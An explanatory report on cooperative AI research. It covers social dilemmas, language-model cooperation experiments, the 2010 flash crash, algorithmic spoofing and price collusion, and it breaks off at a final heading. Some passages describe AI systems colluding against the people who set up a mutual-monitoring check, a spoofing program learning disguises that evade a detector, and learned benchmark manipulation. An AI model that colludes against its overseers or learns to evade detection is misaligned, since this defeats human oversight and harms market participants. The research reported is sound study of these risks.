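# Present-day and future scenarios in cooperative AI research

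## What is cooperative AI research about, and how can interactions between AI systems go wrong?

Cooperative AI research studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people when their interests only partly agree. Examples include pricing programs that compete for the same customers, assistants that bargain for their users, and software agents that share a computer system. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named the field and defined it as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Seven of the paper's eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

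They argued that AI research had focused too much on rivalry. Many of its best-known successes came in chess, go and two-player poker, which are games of pure conflict. Whatever one player wins the other loses, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Using a rough keyword search to sort citations, they found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. Pure conflict is rare outside games, because adding a third player usually gives two of them a reason to cooperate, if only against the third.

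Most real dealings are mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a sale but disagree about the price. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an introductory course, says that virtually all dealings between people are of this kind. It also gives a practical reason for the field to focus on them: companies already have a commercial motive to make agents with identical goals work well together.

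The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that supports this research and has a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. In June 2026 the foundation launched a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency.

### What cooperation requires

Dafoe and colleagues sort the capabilities that cooperation needs under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

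Understanding means predicting what others will do, which often depends on knowing what they want. Suppose two researchers can each work on either of two problems. The first prefers one of the problems and would like the second to join. The second is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If the second does not know which problem the first prefers, they may end up working on different ones, which is worse for both.

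Communication closes such gaps as long as nobody gains by lying, but it is much less effective when interests conflict. Suppose two drivers are heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Talking doesn't help, because each has a reason to announce "I am not turning" and to pretend not to have heard the other. A driver could settle the matter through commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a course of action in a way others can believe. If one driver visibly cannot turn the wheel, the other's best move is to swerve.

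Institutions are the rules within which the parties act. The loosest are conventions, such as driving on the right, which work because everyone follows the same rule. People who break norms also face disapproval, and those who break laws or treaties face formal penalties.

Dafoe and colleagues illustrate all this with self-driving cars and pandemic preparation. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and estimates put the economic damage in the tens of trillions of dollars. Nearly every country would gain from more work on vaccines, better disease surveillance and pooled reserves of supplies, yet the world struggles to prepare. Governments have to understand one another well enough to divide the cost when both the expected harm and the ability to pay differ from country to country. They have to communicate honestly about matters they would rather hide, such as a new outbreak or the state of their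 hospitals. They can easily promise to share supplies in a quiet year, but the pressure to break that promise is greatest in a crisis, so they need some means of commitment. Any global institution that coordinates these efforts needs both technical competence and legitimacy in the eyes of states that distrust each other. Dafoe and colleagues do not expect AI research to take on such problems soon, but they use the example to show how valuable better cooperation could be.

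### Agents, principals and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In this literature, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting on its own over several steps. A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. An agent's principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. Research on AI alignment asks whether an agent does what its principal wants, which Dafoe and colleagues call a "vertical" problem. Cooperative AI takes the principals' wishes as given and deals mainly with the "horizontal" problem that remains, which is how to get agents to cooperate when they act for different principals whose wishes all count.

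The standard model of how cooperation can fail is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
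| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation would give each agent 3, so switching to it would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, but neither agent can make that switch alone. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party's self-interested choice leaves all of them worse off.

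Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a case with the same structure, one that AI systems might plausibly handle. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it. Each values clean streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar and does not care about the other town's streets. If both give to climate work, each gets 40,000 units of value. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other pays for climate work, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. Each fund does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does, so both clean streets.

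Since neither fund lacks any information, talk alone does not help them, but a conditional commitment would. If the first fund could bind itself to support climate work if and only if the second does, the second would get 40,000 by supporting climate work and 30,000 by not supporting it, so it would support it.

Recent language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma much as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In single-shot games, models from 2025 almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step before answering. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Because the models were told to pursue their own interest, these results are little evidence of how they behave without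 that instruction.

One objection to this approach is that developers could simply build agents to be friendly. The Cooperative AI Foundation grants that no law of nature forces AI agents to act like the self-interested players of game theory, but argues that firms will pay for negotiating agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. The same course unit describes current language models as very accommodating and not very strategic. The results of Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this is no longer a safe assumption when models are instructed to be selfish.

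### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Prisoner's Dilemma is only one pattern of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three, based on the agents' objectives and whether people intended them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite having the same goal. For example, drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but a mix of the two is deadly, even though no driver wants a crash. Agents that share a goal and can talk can easily avoid this, because one can announce its choice and the rest can follow, and nobody gains by lying. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems improve, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources.

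They use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that all parties could have improved on, whether or not anyone fights. Their everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. A single diner gains from this, but if every diner's assistant does the same, the booking systems fill up with reservations that nobody will use, and everyone finds it harder to eat out.

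Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of others, when the agents were meant to compete or act independently. For example, firms that collude to fix prices make their customers pay more. Economists call it tacit collusion when the parties do this without any agreement or direct communication. Collusion can also undermine AI safety, because several safety proposals rely on one system to check another's work. These proposals fail if the two systems learn to cooperate against the people who set up the check.

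Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors behind these failures: information that only some agents have; network effects, through which a small change in a few agents spreads to the whole group; selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour; destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops; difficulty making credible commitments and building trust; emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that a group has but none of its members has alone; and security weaknesses that arise only when agents interact.

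More capable AI does not solve all of these problems, and it may produce worse results when the agents' own goals work against the desired outcome, as in conflict and collusion. Remedies for one problem can also make another worse. Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to serve under a coordinating agent may make them too willing to go along with other agents, which makes collusion more likely. Training them to compete and resist exploitation may make them quick to escalate. The argument rests on a handful of incidents whose causes are still partly unclear. Even without those incidents, a developer who wants agents to cooperate in one setting and stay independent in another has to teach them to tell the two settings apart.

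### Why aligning each agent is not enough

These problems can arise even when every agent has almost the right goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with a small game in which two agents' goals can be arbitrarily close to humanity's, yet the agents still produce the worst possible result.

The two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level for its own part, a whole number from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. People care only about the quality of the service, and they are not players in the game. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower number, 2 if the agents tied, or 0 if it picked the higher number. If both pick 7, the service has quality 7 and each agent gets 9.

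An agent that expects the other to pick some level *q* gets *q* + 2 by matching it. Going higher yields only *q*, because the service is no better and the bonus goes to the other agent. Going one lower yields (*q* − 1) + 4 = *q* + 3. So the best reply is always to undercut by exactly one, until there is no lower number left. Starting from the best outcome, the replies run as follows.

| Change | A's level | B's level | A's payoff | B's payoff | Service quality |
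|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| A undercuts | 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| B undercuts | 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| A undercuts | 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| B undercuts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| A undercuts | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B undercuts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A undercuts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B matches | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both agents choose once, at the same time, so the sequence describes their reasoning, not a series of moves. It ends at (0, 0), the only Nash equilibrium. Each agent gets 2 instead of a possible 9, and people get a service of no quality. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that common learning methods in which an agent considers only its own payoff would also lead to (0, 0).

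The agents can be better aligned than a bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 may suggest, because the bonus can shrink as the quality scale gets finer. An agent that undercuts to break a tie loses one step of quality and gains half the bonus, so undercutting benefits the agent whenever the bonus is worth more than two steps. With steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.03 is enough to bring quality down from 7 to 0, although neither agent's payoff ever differs from the quality people receive by more than 0.03. The game can also represent two agents that are each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, where the two groups disagree slightly.

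This game, in which the reasoning leads all the way down to zero, is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. The economist Kaushik Basu published the dilemma in 1994 to illustrate how standard game theory can lead to very unintuitive outcomes. In the original story, two travellers report the value of an antique to an airline manager, and each has a reason to report slightly less than the other. People often don't follow this logic, and *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) notes that behaviour in experiments has repeatedly departed from the equilibrium. The newer language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested on a shorter version with four levels did not share this tendency. An AI agent may therefore fall into this trap more reliably than a person would.

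The game proves that near-perfect alignment of each agent does not guarantee a good joint result. It does not show how often real situations have this structure, and someone could often change a system that rewards whoever does the worse job. Hammond and colleagues draw the same lesson about alignment and add that well-aligned agents can do less to improve matters when their principals are badly at odds.

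### Playing again and again

The best-known solution to a social dilemma is for the same partners to meet again, so that a player who defects today risks the other defecting tomorrow. One strategy that uses this threat is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other first defects, and from then on always defects.

Suppose two agents with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma table both play this way, and after every round another follows with probability *p*. Cooperating throughout gives each agent an expected total of 3 / (1 − *p*). An agent that defects now gets 4 immediately and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one third or more, so two entirely selfish agents can then cooperate in every round, and neither gains by stopping.

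Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move, so a partner who lapses can win cooperation back. The strategy became famous for its success in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Dafoe and colleagues point out that it works well partly because a partner can quickly work out what it will do.

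Repeated interaction can't always sustain cooperation, including in some cases where the stakes are highest. Some encounters happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example. Cooperation can also fail when the agents know when their interaction will end. If both know that round ten is the last, they have no future to protect and will defect in that round. Round nine then cannot affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They avoid this outcome only if the interaction has no known end or they are unsure what the other side has worked out.

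Even an open-ended game may go badly, because it has many equilibria. The folk theorem, a group of results in game theory, shows that when players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of payoffs can be stable, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if everyone else worked against it. Stable outcomes include permanent cooperation, permanent defection, and lopsided arrangements in which one side gives way more often. Two agents that settle on different patterns may each think the other is cheating. Cooperation can also be fragile. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, where news of a defection spreads through a social network, a gradual change in conditions can suddenly move the group from full cooperation to none.

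In experiments, language models cooperated more when they met the same partners repeatedly, but information about a new partner's past helped less. Tewolde and colleagues scored cooperation from 0 per cent (everyone defects) to 100 per cent (everyone cooperates). The average was 7 per cent in single-shot games and 59 per cent when the same agents met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. When partners changed every round and each agent saw only a record of its new partner's past behaviour, the average was 32 per cent. It fell to 23 per cent when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. With changing partners, the models also cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of how a reputation system should work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026)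 reports that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, its agents all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

Competition between models can increase or reduce cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually displace lower-scoring ones. In single-shot games, this removed the few cooperators and lowered the average from 7 per cent to 2. In repeated games with a fixed partner, it raised the average from 59 per cent to 99, because the models that sustained cooperation scored higher. Before any such selection, two other arrangements did better than repetition. The average was 70 per cent when agents could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew, and 80 per cent when they could sign contracts that attached payments to each action. Unlike repetition, both require a third party or an enforcement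 system that every agent trusts. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these arrangements, so agents that expect each other to defect can still be correct.

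## What has already gone wrong when simple trading and pricing programs met?

Unlike the language models in these experiments, the programs behind two well-known accidents in real markets could not reason about what a partner might do. Most followed fixed rules that made sense for their owners, and the accidents came from how those rules interacted.

### A $23 million book about flies

In 2011 a researcher in Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers also offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen tracked the two sellers' prices and worked out the rules behind them.

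Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The two multipliers combine to about 1.26843, so each full round raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent. After *n* rounds, a starting price of $100 becomes $100 × 1.26843ⁿ.

| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | about $1,080 |
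| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

At one round a day, this takes just over seven weeks. Eisen did not see the starting price, so $100 is only a plausible guess. The real price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

This is a feedback loop, because each program's output is the other's input. Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Given profnath's rule, any mark-up by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent would have raised prices.

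Each rule was reasonable on its own. Eisen guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the competition, while bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. Bordeebook would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin. Neither seller had given its program a maximum price.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed. Bordeebook's price followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so its program was still using the same rule. The episode probably did little harm, since buyers could still get a used copy. The sellers gained nothing, unlike firms whose algorithms keep prices at a level that customers will pay.

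### The crash of 6 May 2010

A feedback loop can do far more damage when it runs in seconds and other markets depend on the price. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points. The fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010). Conitzer and Oesterheld put it at about 9 per cent and use this "flash crash" as their first example of why interactions between AI systems need study. The 9 per cent seems to include losses from earlier in the day, when fears about the European economy had already pushed the Dow down by 2.5 per cent (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

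The official account of the crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, produced jointly by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. It draws partly on *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), who had records of every trade in the market where the crash began, including which trading account made it.

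That market trades the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The regulators did not name the company, but CNNMoney notes that press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed.

The company left the selling to a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If traders had exchanged 20,000 contracts in the last minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If they had exchanged 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000. The rule works well when high volume means that many people want to buy.

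On that afternoon, high volume often came from the same contracts changing hands again and again. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little at any time. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. After buying from the fund, they soon had to sell, often to each other. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that Gary Gensler, then chair of the CFTC, called this "hot potato volume". The repeated trading raised the volume, and so the amount that the fund's program aimed to sell. Over the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

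Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and simultaneously selling shares, or funds that track the index, to profit from the difference in price. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Shortly before the lowest point, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further.

At 2:45:28 the market had buy orders left for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number that morning. The price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second. It fell the last 6 of those points in 5 milliseconds, as stop orders for roughly 400 contracts went through. A stop order sells automatically once the price falls to a certain level, so one fall can trigger sales that push the price down further.

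At that point an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt. The exchange then reopened with an auction, and prices steadied. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

Trading in individual shares was more severely disrupted. As the E-mini recovered, many stop orders from ordinary investors were still reaching a stock market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

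### How much blame do the fast traders deserve?

In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They describe a practice these firms also follow on ordinary days. When a price is about to fall, a fast trader sells to the last few buyers at the current price and then posts a new offer one step lower. This brings the fall forward by a few milliseconds, and slower traders get a worse price. In calm markets the practice adds to volume without pushing prices in any one direction, but when nearly everyone is selling, it speeds up the decline.

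They also suspect a longer-term effect. If slower dealers keep losing to faster ones, staying in the market all day becomes more expensive for them, so they hold less and can absorb less in a crisis. The researchers could not measure this cost because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results.

The later version in the *Journal of Finance* is more cautious and draws no causal conclusions. Kirilenko and colleagues found there that the relation between price changes and the fast traders' holdings did not change during the crash, whereas it did for slower dealers. This is evidence that fast traders did not suddenly panic as a group. They may still have done harm, since a rule that does little damage on most days can do a lot when buyers are scarce.

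The Los Angeles Times reported that some high-frequency firms' programs left the market, which led to further falls. The paper said this weakened the industry's main defence, that its trading lets others buy and sell whenever they want. Over the whole day, however, high-frequency traders traded more contracts than usual. Their share of volume fell from 34 per cent on the three previous days to 29 per cent, but total volume more than doubled. Some firms may still have left during the worst minutes.

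The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed the emphasis on the fund. It pointed out that the fund made less than 5 per cent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that it sold more than half of its order while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a customer, but the first figure weakens the simplest version of the feedback explanation. The program was selling well below its 9 per cent target in those minutes, so it cannot have driven the fall alone.

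A share of volume can also mislead, because much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues looked instead at investors who were building up or reducing large positions. In the minutes before the crash, these investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The fund itself sold a similar number, 35,000, during the decline, and the fast traders could hold only a small fraction of that. Most plausibly, the fund's order created more selling than the fast traders could absorb, and their trading then made the fall quicker and deeper.

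Other researchers have found signs of trouble hours before the crash, or have argued that the usual link between the prices of futures and shares broke down. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and stressed that the markets had been unsettled all day. The crash is relevant to cooperative AI whether or not it had a single culprit, because several programs with different owners and purposes produced a result that nearly all of the owners would have wanted to avoid.

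### What circuit breakers can and cannot stop

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. The five-second halt in the E-mini was one, and prices began to recover right after it. Nothing about the European economy changed in those five seconds, so the halt itself probably helped.

Kirilenko and colleagues explain how a trading halt could have helped when prices were falling. In continuous trading, everyone tries to act before everyone else. During a halt nobody can trade first, and the auction afterwards gathers the waiting orders and sets one price for all of them. Buyers who would not have stepped in alone can then return together. The researchers prefer such pauses to taxes or limits on fast trading because they expect fast traders to pass the costs on to other investors.

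Individual shares had no equivalent protection across all American exchanges. Within weeks, the chair of the SEC said the agency was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial for companies in the S&P 500. If a share's price changed by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes on every exchange. In September the SEC extended the trial to the broader Russell 1000 index and some index funds.

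Such a rule would have caught the shares that lost more than half their value in minutes, but not a fall like the E-mini's, which was only 5.1 per cent over 13 minutes. Any threshold can miss slower or smaller spirals, and lowering it would interrupt more ordinary trading. A pause also cannot prevent a fall that reflects real bad news, although it can give people time to check.

The coverage of a trading halt matters as much as its threshold, because if one market stops while connected markets stay open, traders can move their selling there. CME Group therefore urged regulators to adopt the same limits everywhere. It also wanted them to abolish "stub quotes", token offers to buy at a price such as one cent, which can turn into real trades once the serious buyers have gone. Some traders doubted that these changes would be enough. In Euromoney's *Markets*, Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis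 Trading blamed the market's structure and predicted another crash.

### Programs that learn to mislead a market

In both accidents, the programs reacted to prices without any attempt to deceive. A program can also make money by misleading other traders about the market, and circuit breakers offer little protection against this if prices move only slightly.

In spoofing, a trader places orders that it does not intend to carry out. Other traders can see the orders waiting in a market and take many buy orders as a sign that the price will rise. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) studied this in a simulated market. The spoofer bought shares, placed large buy orders just below the best current bid, waited for the price to rise and then sold. In one run it bought a share at 99,908 and sold it at 100,102. Without the false orders, the same trader sold at 100,044.

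They then set two learning systems against each other. The first rewrote the spoofer's orders to look like a legitimate dealer's, and the second, a detector, tried to tell the rewritten orders from the dealer's. Each time a disguise worked, they retrained the detector on it and let the first system try again.

| Strategy | Average payoff | Effect on price, compared with original | Caught by earlier detector | Caught after retraining |
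|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same trading, no false orders | 324 | 0% | – | – |

Every new disguise evaded the existing detector almost completely, but the spoofer had to behave more and more like an honest dealer. From the second disguise on, the spoofer earned no more than it would have without spoofing. This is encouraging for regulators who can keep retraining their detectors, though a new disguise works until they have examples of it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that more sophisticated spoofing could still emerge.

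Wang and Wellman wrote the original spoofing strategy themselves, and their system learned only to hide it. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), a program found manipulation on its own. Trades in the simulated market determined a benchmark, a published figure used to set payments in other contracts. One trader held such contracts outside the market. Through reinforcement learning, its program learned by trial and error which actions brought the most profit.

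The program learned to make trades that lost money in the market but moved the benchmark, and its outside contracts gained more than the trades cost. Anyone holding the opposite side of those contracts would lose. The experiment shows that a program can learn this kind of manipulation, but it gives little evidence of how well it would work against alert opponents, because the other traders in the simulation followed simple strategies that they could not adapt in response.

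Real markets may offer similar opportunities. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) derives the conditions under which a learning algorithm would discover spoofing, and finds that data from the Nasdaq stock exchange meet them. This is a prediction from a simplified model, not proof that real algorithms have done it. If one did, the law would be difficult to apply, because the SEC defines manipulation as intentional conduct designed to deceive investors, and the program's owner may have asked only for profit.

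## Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Unlike the two programs that pushed a textbook's price above $23 million, newer pricing software adjusts its prices according to the profits they bring in. That should prevent absurd prices, but two such programs might learn by trial and error that both earn more when neither undercuts the other. Customers would then pay cartel prices even though the sellers had never agreed to fix them.

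### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Suppose firms A and B sell similar products that cost 1 each to supply. Each of 100 customers can buy from A, B or neither. Lower prices attract customers, but some prefer one product to the other, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival still keeps some customers. The figures below come from solving the market model used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the best-known experiment on this question.

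| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 6 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 27 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 | 16 |

The competitive price, or Nash price, is 1.47, because the firms are in a Nash equilibrium when both charge it. The joint-monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose, is 1.92. Each firm earns about 50% more when both charge 1.92 than when both charge 1.47, but the higher price is not stable in a single round. If B charges 1.92, A does best to charge 1.66, which raises A's profit to 41.2 and cuts B's to 20.1. B then has a reason to cut its own price, and their successive responses bring prices down to 1.47. The firms face a social dilemma like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their customers benefit from lower prices when the firms fail to solve it.

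Repeated competition can remove the incentive to undercut. If undercutting today leads to competitive prices in every later round, A gains 7.5 now and loses 11.4 in each of those rounds. Staying at 1.92 is worthwhile as long as A values a profit in the next round at about 40 per cent or more of the same profit today.

Researchers measure how far a pair of sellers has moved towards the monopoly outcome with a collusion index:

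(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index runs from 0 per cent at competitive profits to 100 per cent at monopoly profits. If each firm earns 32, the index is (32 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), or about 85 per cent. Each firm earns 32 when both charge about 1.77, which is only two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Sellers can therefore make most of the extra profit while charging well below the monopoly price.

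### Learning prices by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a simple program that uses Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous round and a column for every price it may charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price after that pair. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

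After each round, the program updates the one cell it has just used. With the settings Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the rule is:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

Suppose the old estimate is 600, the seller earns 32, and the best estimate in the next situation's row is 620. The term in brackets is 32 + 589 = 621, so the new estimate is 510 + 93, or about 603. The factor of 0.95 makes the program weight profit in the next round almost as heavily as profit in the current round, which gives it a reason to avoid a price war.

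A program that always chose the price with the highest estimate might never try a better one. So the program starts by choosing prices at random and does so less often over time. After a million rounds, it picks a random price less than 2 per cent of the time.

Each program received only past prices and its own profit, and had no information about costs, customers or the rival's aims. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

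### What the learners settled on

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, running 1,000 sessions for each. Each session continued until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average index ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across the combinations. They then took one combination with an average of 85 per cent and varied the market.

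| Market | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Two sellers, demand that changes at random | 70–80% |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

More sellers made collusion weaker, as theory predicts. In many experiments with people, tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers but almost disappears with four, although some more recent experiments have found that people collude about as well as these programs. The programs colluded surprisingly well when sellers had unequal costs and had to settle both how high prices should be and how to divide the gain, with the less efficient firm receiving the larger share.

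High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a badly trained program may charge too much by mistake. Economists therefore ask whether something deters the sellers from undercutting each other. Calvano and colleagues tested this by waiting until the programs had settled, forcing one to cut its price for a single round, and then letting both follow their learned rules again.

In the next round the other program cut its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, a fall of 13 per cent. Prices then climbed back, in most cases reaching their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the cutting seller's total profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average. With the cut that brought the largest immediate gain, the seller ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases.

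Economists call the rival's response a punishment. The rule these programs learned lets high prices return after a punishment, whereas the grim trigger keeps prices low permanently. A program that experiments will sooner or later undercut its rival by accident, so two programs using the grim trigger would soon be stuck at low prices.

A second check removed the conditions that make punishment effective. When the programs could not remember past prices, the index fell nearly to the level that rounding to the 15 available prices would produce. When the next round's profit counted for only 35 per cent as much as the current round's, the index fell to 16 per cent. The programs therefore learned to compete when threats of punishment could not work, which is hard to explain if the method just tends to overprice.

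### Collusion or poor learning?

Several researchers still doubt that these programs learn to collude in any meaningful sense. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* by Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) collects many of their objections. Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to the programs ending their experiments before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Epivent and Lambin found that the programs also react to a price rise as if to punish it, even after settling on prices below the competitive level. A seller trying to keep prices high would have no reason to punish a rival in either case.

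*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the forced price cut and added a forced price rise. It concluded that the programs may just return to their usual prices after any disturbance. A theoretical analysis, *Learning to Charge More* (2025), shows how Q-learning can lock in high prices without any threat. Once experimentation ends, the sellers keep those prices because they have never learned what undercutting would earn them.

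The original experiment contains a partial answer. After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next round before prices recovered. A system that was merely drifting back to its usual prices would not be expected to move further from them first. Calvano and colleagues also worked out the best reply to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions both programs were already playing it, so they had not missed a chance to profit by undercutting. On average, a program lost only 0.2 per cent of its profit by not playing the best reply.

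This answers the objection that the programs learned poorly, but only for the prices they normally charged. In situations they rarely met, they made larger mistakes, and their responses varied widely from session to session. "Collusion" seems a fair word for the result if it means high prices sustained by a threat, but it should not suggest that the programs had any general understanding of the market.

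The result also depends on the learning method. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* by Frick (2026) describes work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who gave programs enough economic knowledge to estimate what the prices they didn't charge would have earned. Prices then typically fell to the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs without this knowledge do learn genuine collusion if they experiment at random. Both findings can be true because they concern programs with different knowledge. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that certain other learning algorithms will never learn to collude, so a regulator cannot infer much just from knowing that a firm's pricing software learns.

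### Would it happen within a firm's lifetime?

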